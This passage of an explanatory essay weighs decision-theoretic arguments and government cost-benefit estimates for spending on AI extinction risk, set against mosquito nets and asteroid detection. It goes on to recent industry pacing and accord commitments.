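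Their figures for asteroids are much better supported. Astronomers have tracked most of the large ones, and the chance that one of the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million. *Summary*, Thornley's short account of the paper, reports that spending $1.2 billion to find the rest would lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion. A donor can therefore buy a well-supported chance of 1 in 300 billion or a poorly supported chance of 1 in 100,000 for roughly the same price.

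### From eight billion lives to 25 billion

If an AI catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive, the grant saves 80,000 of them in expectation:

8 billion × 1 in 100,000 = 80,000 lives

$1 billion ÷ 80,000 = $12,500 per life

For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use GiveWell's 2020 estimate that mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, and Hazem assumed the same price in 2026. If that price holds for very large sums, $1 billion spent on nets saves 250,000 people. Someone who counts only the present population should therefore buy nets, because the grant costs about three times as much per life. Their reason is the grant's lower expected value, which has nothing to do with Pascal's mugging.

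The grant loses to nets because Greaves and MacAskill used a cautiously low p(doom). With p(doom) at 1%, the bottom of the range they found among experts, the grant's chance of averting a catastrophe rises to 1 in 10,000 and the cost per life falls to $1,250. At 5%, the cost is $250. Without counting future people, the grant beats nets if p(doom) is above about 0.3% and the money would avert 1% of catastrophes. If it would avert only 0.01% of them, the cost per life is $25,000 with p(doom) at 5%.

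At the original one-in-100,000 chance, the grant matches the nets only if we count future generations. That takes 25 billion lives at stake, since a one-in-100,000 chance of saving 25 billion people is worth 250,000 lives.

| Lives at stake | What this assumes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Only people alive today count | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 25 billion | About 17 billion future people also count | 250,000 | $4,000 |
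| 12 trillion | Humanity lasts 87,000 years | 120 million | about $8 |
| 100 trillion | Humanity lasts a million years, with ten billion lives per century | 1 billion | $1 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10<sup>19</sup> | a hundred-millionth of a cent |

The stake starts to decide the result in the second row, where it is still far from astronomical. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) makes the same comparison for a $10,000 donation. According to the summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI safety beats nets if humanity lasts just 265 years, assuming a population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years.

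The case for other ways of preventing extinction depends much more on a vast future than the case for AI safety does. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, if 100 trillion lives are at stake, $100 saves 100 lives when spent on AI safety, 0.025 when spent on bed nets, 0.02 when spent on pandemic prevention and 0.00003 when spent on asteroid detection. Pandemic prevention and asteroid detection beat bed nets only on larger estimates of the number of future lives.

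Those larger estimates come from giving small probabilities to enormous populations. If humanity settled the Milky Way, Greaves and MacAskill's table allows for 10<sup>36</sup> lives. A one in a trillion chance of that is enough on its own to produce their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup>. (Thorstad's argument that later centuries may be just as dangerous as this one is a reason to expect far fewer.)

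### The charge of fanaticism

If we count a few future generations, the grant has a higher expected value than the nets. But the nets would almost certainly save about 250,000 people, while the grant has a 99.999% chance of averting nothing. Choosing the grant may look like *fanaticism*, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good outweighs any sure good.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a starker choice between saving 1,000 lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Greaves and MacAskill accept that saving the thousand seems at least permissible, and they call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

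They reply, first, that every way of avoiding fanaticism seems to have implausible consequences of its own, and second, that a one-in-100,000 chance isn't small enough for fanaticism to be a concern. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, a tenth of the grant's chance of averting a catastrophe, and people don't consider it fanatical for cyclists to wear helmets.

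*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the helmet example but objects that it doesn't justify arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. This is a good objection, because a helmet costs a few dollars, whereas spending a billion dollars on AI safety means giving up 250,000 lives that bed nets would have saved. The example shows that a one in a million chance can be worth something, but not how much anyone should give up for it.

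Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about individuals. They think a small donation does roughly as much good per dollar as a large one, since charities accept any amount and the first dollars usually do the most good. A donor who gives $10,000 would then have a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe. (The working paper mentions a $10 billion grant here, but one in ten billion is the right share for a $1 billion grant.) They doubt we make everyday decisions based on chances that small. The nearest example they find is putting on a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they concede that people may do it for other reasons.

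So the chance may be too small for the donor but large enough for society, even though the cost per life is the same for both. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities, which psychologists have found unreliable. They tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't undermine their case.

### Is one in 100,000 below anybody's threshold?

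The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists three thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks the choice is "subjective within reason". The table adds two thresholds from debates about AI and existential risk.

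| Threshold | The $1 billion grant (1 in 100,000) | A $10,000 donation (1 in 10 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (a LessWrong commenter) | Ignore | Ignore |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Ignore | Ignore |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Count | Ignore |
| 1 in 1 million (Lewis) | Count | Ignore |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Count | Count |

So the grant is below two of these thresholds and above the other three. But Buffon's reason for his threshold is weak. A 56-year-old man may not worry about dying today, but he still wears a seat belt to avoid a much smaller risk.

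The verdict also changes easily. If p(doom) is 5%, the grant has a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting the catastrophe and passes Buffon's test. The original grant passes Condorcet's test, but if two foundations split it and each considers only its own $500 million, each half has a 1 in 200,000 chance and fails.

A fixed threshold has another problem, which Pruss (2022) illustrates with a game. Suppose a machine picks a whole number at random from −1 to 999,998 and pays you that many dollars. You lose a dollar if it picks −1, but on average you win about $500,000. But each number has a one in a million chance of coming up, so if you follow Buffon and ignore every outcome that unlikely, you have nothing left to consider. Pruss uses the game to argue for amending the rule rather than abandoning it.

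Dividing a risk into hours or minutes causes the same trouble, and Kosonen says it would be mad to ignore a serious danger because it can be divided this way. The rule also implies that a ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is worth no more than a blank piece of paper.

### Which small probability should we ignore?

A threshold could apply to p(doom), to the probability of a vast future, or to the chance of averting doom. Kosonen considers an argument against longtermism based on each version and rejects all three arguments.

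She thinks p(doom) is clearly too high to ignore, and that enough people are likely to live in the future even if we leave out space settlement and digital minds. She finds the third argument, that our own actions are too unlikely to make a difference, the best of the three, since for many of us that chance may well fall below a reasonable threshold. She replies that applying the threshold to each person's chance separately leads groups to disaster, and that if it is applied to the group's chance instead, it no longer counts against longtermism. A commenter under the *Summary* objects that a utilitarian donor compares the options actually available and has no control over what everyone else does.

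A more sophisticated rule, *tail discounting*, trims a small probability of the very best outcomes and the same probability of the very worst, rather than ignoring every improbable outcome. Suppose that we trim 0.01% at each end and that an AI catastrophe is the worst possible outcome.

- Without the grant, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, which leaves 0.09% after trimming.
- With the grant, it is 0.099%, which leaves 0.089%.

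The difference is still 0.001 percentage points, so the grant keeps its full value. If p(doom) had been 0.005%, the whole catastrophe would have been trimmed away, and the grant would have been worthless. The claim that p(doom) is high is therefore relevant under this rule, because the grant's value depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

But the same feature makes tail discounting useless against the stranger who offers to fix God's coin. Heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50%, so trimming 0.01% from each end of the distribution removes neither. The stranger's minuscule effect on the odds is still multiplied by ten bajillion people, so a victim who uses tail discounting still hands over the wallet.

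Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most real decisions are like this. A vote slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, and work on extinction risk does the same for humanity's chance of survival. A rule against small probabilities doesn't apply to such cases because only the *difference* in probability is small.

### A ceiling on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, which philosophers call *bounded utility*. Extra lives always make an outcome better, but each adds less than the one before.

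For example, suppose saving *n* lives has value *n*/(1 + *n*/*C*), where the ceiling *C* is a trillion. Saving 1,000 lives is then worth almost exactly 1,000, but saving a quintillion is worth only about a trillion. A one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion has an expected value of about 1, so saving the 1,000 for certain is much better.

The grant does better. Averting the catastrophe is worth nearly a trillion if a vast future follows, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of that is worth about ten million, compared with 250,000 for the nets. The nets would be better only if the ceiling were below about 25 billion, which would mean that saving everyone alive and every future generation is worth no more than 25 billion times as much as saving one person. A ceiling that low is hard to defend, so bounded utility rules out the gamble for a quintillion lives but not the grant.

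Putting a ceiling on the value of the world as a whole can even strengthen the case for the grant. Under the same formula, an extra life in a world of 100 trillion people adds only about a ten-thousandth as much value as it would in a nearly empty one. Tarsney points out that someone who expects humanity to survive and flourish will therefore see little value in saving a life now, because in their view the world is already close to the ceiling. They may prefer even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

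This version of the theory also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts, because how much value another life adds depends on how many good lives there have already been. A donor might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or whether other galaxies are inhabited, before deciding whether to buy nets.

### Fifty thousand deals with the devil

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three unpleasant features. In their opening story, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. That seems an excellent deal, so you accept. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and keeps making similar offers.

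| Trades | Years of life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | about 50% |
| 11,507 | 10<sup>11,507</sup> | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for an inconceivably long life, and you die that night. You can respond to the story in three ways.

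- *Be reckless.* Accept every trade, and give up a certain year of life for practically no chance of anything. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- *Be timid.* Refuse one of the trades, although the probability barely falls and the devil may increase the payoff as much as he likes.
- *Give up transitivity.* Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

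Every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight loss of probability. The devil can repeat this trade until the probability is as close to zero as he wants. If "better than" is transitive, the final ticket must be better than the original, so the theory is reckless.

Thresholds and ceilings are both forms of timidity. A threshold doesn't even guarantee a sensible result here. Someone who follows Buffon will accept 9,205 trades and refuse the next because it would bring the probability just below 1 in 10,000. By then they have given up a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that will almost certainly fail.

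Recklessness has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, is better than any finite good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* concludes that a fanatic should spend all their time looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite value. That would leave no time for AI safety, unless AI safety were the best way to pursue infinite value.

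Greaves and MacAskill appeal to this paradox when they say that the consequences of avoiding fanaticism may be too hard to accept. The paradox shows that both rejecting and accepting fanaticism have unwelcome consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas don't say which we should accept.

### Wilkinson's defence, and a middle way

In his 2022 paper *In Defense of Fanaticism*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that we should prefer a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of a modest one. A short account of the paper, on the same site as Thornley's *Summary*, begins with a choice between two charities for a £1,500 donation. One distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life. The other hopes to simulate brains on computers, so that valuable life could continue indefinitely.

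According to Tarsney, defences like Wilkinson's need one of two kinds of assumption. The first kind limits how far a person may go to avoid risk, which rules out refusing the devil's better offers. The second says that parts of the world our choices can't affect shouldn't influence what we choose, so a donor may ignore the Egyptians. Both are attractive, but someone who finds fanaticism absurd may think it more likely that one of them is false.

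Tarsney's own argument rests on weaker assumptions. It addresses people who would always choose a sure benefit over a small enough change in probability, however much is at stake. Suppose the world will turn out in one of three equally likely ways. Each number below is a quantity of benefits.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
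| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one benefit in every world, then takes away four in one world, a different one each time. Someone who accepts all three trades starts with four guaranteed benefits and ends with three. With 100,000 worlds instead of three, each trade carries only a 1 in 100,000 risk of a large loss, but making all 100,000 trades still leaves the person worse off for sure. So anyone who accepts such trades on principle must prefer each position to the one before, yet prefer the first to the last.

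The argument refutes the principle that a 1 in 100,000 change in probability is never worth a sure sacrifice. It is weaker against a foundation that turns down one grant, because going round the whole circle at $1 billion per decision would cost $100 trillion. Tarsney himself mentions the length of the circle as a partial excuse for people who would ignore even smaller differences.

He prefers a middle position, in which reason doesn't require people to be either fanatical or anti-fanatical. On this view, a donor may have no settled preference between nets and a small reduction in the risk of extinction, and can choose either, as long as later choices are consistent with earlier ones. A foundation could therefore rationally spend $1 billion on AI safety or buy nets instead.

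### How much depends on a vast future

The grant has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. But someone who justifies it by the number of people who might live across the galaxy is relying on a smaller probability, because humanity also has to settle the galaxy. If settlement has a 0.01% chance, the chance of both is one in a billion.

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines how far the general case for longtermism depends on such combinations. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One produces 10,000 years of healthy life in the near future, and the other makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. To find out how much more likely, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for those thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths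 of that labour:

1% × 2 trillionths = 2 in 100 trillion

Tarsney thinks this estimate is almost certainly far too pessimistic. Scaled down proportionally, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate would give $1 million a one in 100 million chance, which is 500,000 times as high.

He then asks how long the benefit would last. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the money had saved, or another intelligent species could have taken our place if we had died out. Either would end the difference the money made. If humanity spreads to other stars, spending on survival is the better choice as long as such events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they must happen less often than about once every 83 million years, which is a demanding condition.

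Nobody knows which of these futures to expect, and this uncertainty strengthens the longtermist's case. Suppose we give interstellar settlement only a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, give a 1 in 1,000 chance that such events occur no more than once in a million years. Spending on survival is then about 47 times better than the alternative. If we also allow slim chances of very fast space travel and of computers that house enormous numbers of happy minds around each star, it becomes at least 160 billion times better.

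The case for longtermism therefore holds if we are willing to maximise expected value. But Tarsney warns that nearly all of longtermism's advantage may come from unlikely assumptions whose joint probability is around 10<sup>−18</sup> or less, which is below every threshold in the table, including Monton's. On more optimistic assumptions, in which $1 million has a one in ten million chance of making the difference and a vast future is fairly likely, the probability could be 10<sup>−8</sup> or higher. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about which assumptions are right.

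The comparison between the grant and the nets doesn't have to depend on any of this. If Greaves and MacAskill are right about the one in 100,000, the grant matches the nets with only 25 billion lives at stake, a number humanity could reach by surviving on Earth for a few more centuries. Whether making the grant is fanatical then depends on a probability close to one in 100,000. A donor who says instead that every $100 saves a trillion lives is assuming that humanity settles the galaxy, or somewhere of similar scale, and has to multiply that probability by the chance of this happening.

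## What a government should pay to reduce the risk

If only people alive today count, a donor with $1 billion should buy mosquito nets rather than make Greaves and MacAskill's grant to AI safety, because the grant costs $12,500 per life saved, compared with about $4,000 for nets. But governments don't usually compare their safety spending with mosquito nets. American agencies will pay several million dollars to save one American life on the roads, and by that standard the grant is cheap. Governments can also pass laws and sign treaties, which no donor can do.

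### Looking for asteroids

Society has already paid to deal with a very unlikely extinction. As *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* explains, asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once every hundred million years, so the chance of a hit in any given century is about one in a million. By 2013, a search costing roughly $100 million had ruled out an imminent impact on that scale. If such an impact would kill all eight billion of us, then

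8 billion × 1 in a million = 8,000 lives

$100 million ÷ 8,000 = $12,500 per life

This is the same price per life as the AI grant, though the probability is ten times smaller. The figures are rough, but they are consistent with the 1 in 150 million that Greaves and MacAskill give for undiscovered large asteroids.

The calculation overstates the value of the search in one respect. If astronomers had found an asteroid on its way, somebody would still have had to deflect it, so the one in a million is the baseline risk and the chance of averting extinction was lower. If humanity would have had a 1 in 10 chance of deflecting the asteroid, the search had a 1 in 10 million chance of saving everyone, at a cost of $125,000 per life. Even if the United States had paid the whole bill and counted only its own 330 million people, it would have spent about $3 million per American life, which is still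 less than its agencies will pay per life saved through road safety.

Hardly anyone calls tracking asteroids a Pascal's mugging, although the probability is tiny and the stake is the whole human race. It cost about 30 cents per American, so nobody had to make an absurd sacrifice. Other astronomers could check both the frequency of impacts and the list of asteroids, and the people asking for the money couldn't strengthen their case by naming a bigger asteroid. The case for AI safety starts from a much higher baseline risk but rests on much weaker evidence, especially about what the money would achieve.

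### What Americans pay to avoid a small risk of death

The standard way for economists to decide how much a government should pay to save lives is to find out how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. They either ask people or look at what people spend on bike helmets and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose people will pay $1,000 on average to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand of them would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life.

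In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Together, these imply a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

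Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could take against all three dangers, from vaccine research to arms control, and expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed five billion people out of nine billion would kill each American with a probability of 5/9, so

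0.1% × 5/9 ≈ 0.055%

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation gave for 2021. Its main figure was $11.8 million. Government analysts also count future benefits for less than present ones, and Shulman and Thornley use the highest of the usual rates, 7% a year. They suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years:

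$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion

The package is therefore worth its $400 billion cost even if only the benefits to Americans count. About 80% of those benefits, or $517 billion, go to Americans who are already alive, so the result doesn't depend on distant generations either. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

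Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out future generations. If a government believed that the loss of all future people would outweigh everything else, it would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Voters could accept a policy that asks them to pay only what their own safety is worth to them.

### Where the 0.1 percentage points come from

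Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match ours in 2025 except in the things we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this "a low bar". This would remove about a twentieth of the risk. The claim is plausible, but they admit that a full defence would need more space than they have.

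Almost $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise is for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They also have a second argument for the pandemic spending, which doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad come about once a century. Lowering the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

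So the AI part has to pass the test by itself. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a life is worth $10 million, the round figure that Charles Jones uses in the 2025 paper discussed below. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is then worth

0.1% × 330 million × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

Discounted at 7% for ten years, that comes to about $1.7 trillion, or $5,000 for every American. A $10 billion programme could achieve far less and still pay for itself. It needs a 1 in 170,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, or 1 in 65,000 under Shulman and Thornley's more cautious assumptions.

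Greaves and MacAskill thought a tenth of that money would buy a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. If they are right, the government would be paying about $300,000 per American life before discounting. The grant is poor value compared with mosquito nets but good value compared with road safety, because a government will pay over a thousand times as much to save one of its own citizens as a donor pays to save a stranger. Someone who cares equally about everyone may find that hard to defend, but it isn't a Pascal's mugging, and governments already decide which safety rules to adopt this way.

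### Jones's answer in shares of GDP

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of measures is worth its price. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) how much a country should spend in total. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by limiting their economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year.

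The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and spending might remove very little of it. Jones's main calculation makes three assumptions about this:

- If nobody spends anything, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger arrives in ten years.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

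Jones then looks for the level of spending at which another dollar would do as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption. Only the last row of the table includes any value for future generations.

| Assumptions | Best level of spending, per year |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
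| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also drew them at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the draws and zero in the remaining third.

The zeros show that a high p(doom) isn't enough even for a whole country. In the model, a country should spend something only if the following product is greater than 1:

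share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years of spending × value of removing that risk, in years of GDP

In the main calculation, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption. With a p(doom) of 1%, half of it removable, the removable risk is worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6. If p(doom) were 10%, the 0.6 would rise to 6. But if a year's GDP would remove only 1% of the removable risk, then even with a p(doom) of 10% the product would be 0.01 × 10 × 6, or 0.6, and the country should spend nothing.

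The percentages in the table look too high by Jones's own figures. The spending in the main calculation lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If removing the whole 1% is worth $100,000 per person, removing a third of it is worth about $33,000. But 15.8% of $85,000 is more than $13,000 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. Jones seems to have counted the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost removes the number of years from the product, which falls to 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best level of spending is then zero. If p(doom) is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the product is 1.5 and spending is worthwhile again.

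A rougher calculation in the same paper gives 1.8% of GDP. It assumes that spending 1% more would lower the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level. The same correction brings this down to about 0.18%, which for the United States is still $50 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

The two papers give very different estimates of how much spending would reduce the risk. Under the assumptions of Jones's main calculation, the first $400 billion would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. Some of the gap may be real, since vaccines and arms control are better understood than AI safety, and the first few billion dollars should each achieve more than the average dollar in a programme the size of the whole economy. But the case for a large budget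 depends on how much spending reduces AI risk, which neither paper measures.

### Can anyone base a budget on these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count, as insurers count accidents, and no well-tested theory to apply, as astronomers apply physics. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard the published probabilities as personal judgements that look more scientific than they are. Shulman and Thornley partly agree, calling the AI estimates the most speculative of the three they use.

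They reply that a decision often requires only that the risk exceed some low value. Suppose the $10 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk from AI over the next decade. To be worth its cost, it needs at least a 1 in 170,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which means p(doom) for the decade must be above about 0.06%. Officials need to decide only whether the risk is above that threshold, not whether it is 1% or 20%. If they refuse to use any estimate and spend nothing, they are acting as if it were below 0.06%.

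This is a good answer about p(doom), but the assumption that the programme would remove 1% of the risk is also a personal judgement, and no survey has asked experts about it. If the programme would remove only 0.01% of the risk, p(doom) for the decade would have to be about 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint therefore applies more strongly to this assumption, which defenders of AI safety discuss less than p(doom).

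Unreliable estimates are also more dangerous when the policy is expensive. If the alarm is false, $10 billion of wasted research costs each American $30. Slowing down AI could cost far more, because people would have to wait longer for whatever AI can do for them. About three million Americans die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost 300,000 American lives, almost as many as a 0.1-point reduction in the risk of extinction would save. If the delay removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if p(doom) was above about 1%. (Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would favour the delay.)

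The survey medians for p(doom) are above 1%, but a quarter of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2024 put it at 1% or less. A government can avoid the argument about p(doom) when it pays for research, but not when it considers a long delay.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) describes a dilemma for policymakers. Rules made too early may be badly designed and hinder progress, but mature research could take decades, and everybody lives with the risk in the meantime. He suggests developing safety practices the way AI companies develop products, by releasing an early version and revising it often. For example, a company might promise to add certain protections if its models reach a certain level of ability. If the dangerous ability never appears, very little has been lost. This approach works for dangers that give some warning,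 but much less well for a catastrophe that comes before anyone has revised the first version.

### When rivals carry on

Even a state or company that takes the risk seriously may not be able to do much about it alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. They warned that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally (thezvi reprints their letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI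 accounted for this pressure in its rules in 2025 by reserving the right to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar ones.

Anthropic has now tested how much one company can do. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese companies is seldom more than six to 12 months.

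The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research at the company continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress still happens. The group expects a larger effect from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every leading company.

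| Waiting period | Median delay until AI can do all AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates assume the waiting periods stay in force as AI speeds up its own development. The second row also assumes they start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement. The estimates come from a model of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

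The chance that two or three extra days would avert doom isn't obviously tiny. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, The Indian Express). Suppose that p(doom) is 10% and that one extra year would remove a tenth of it, or one percentage point. If every day of that year is equally useful, two and a half days lower p(doom) by about 1 in 15,000, which would save half a million people in expectation. The six weeks may also make the delayed model safer, which this estimate doesn't include.

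But some days of delay may be more useful than others, and the delay could increase the overall risk if a less careful company takes the lead while Anthropic waits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), citing a newsletter, reports Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company would mostly change which company is in front. Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in October.

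The usual reply is that the leaders should slow down together and let others verify it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by single companies. A government can require this of every company within its borders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may make sense to start with domestic rules before any international deal.

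How much a country can do for safety on its own depends on its lead. If American companies are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, the United States can use some of that time for safety work without losing first place. Amodei appears to think this could be enough, because he believes the right choices can make the risks very small and that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

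An agreement between countries would also make them willing to fund more expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the United States should not fund it alone. If other countries paid half, the American share would be $500 billion, which is less than the measure is worth to the United States, and the other countries would get the same protection for their own people.

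### What the White House accord can change

The main American commitment so far is much less demanding for the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour during training and use. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor is to assess it, and a board committee is to make sure problems get fixed.

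The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out, the accord has no penalties and no rules on who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply.

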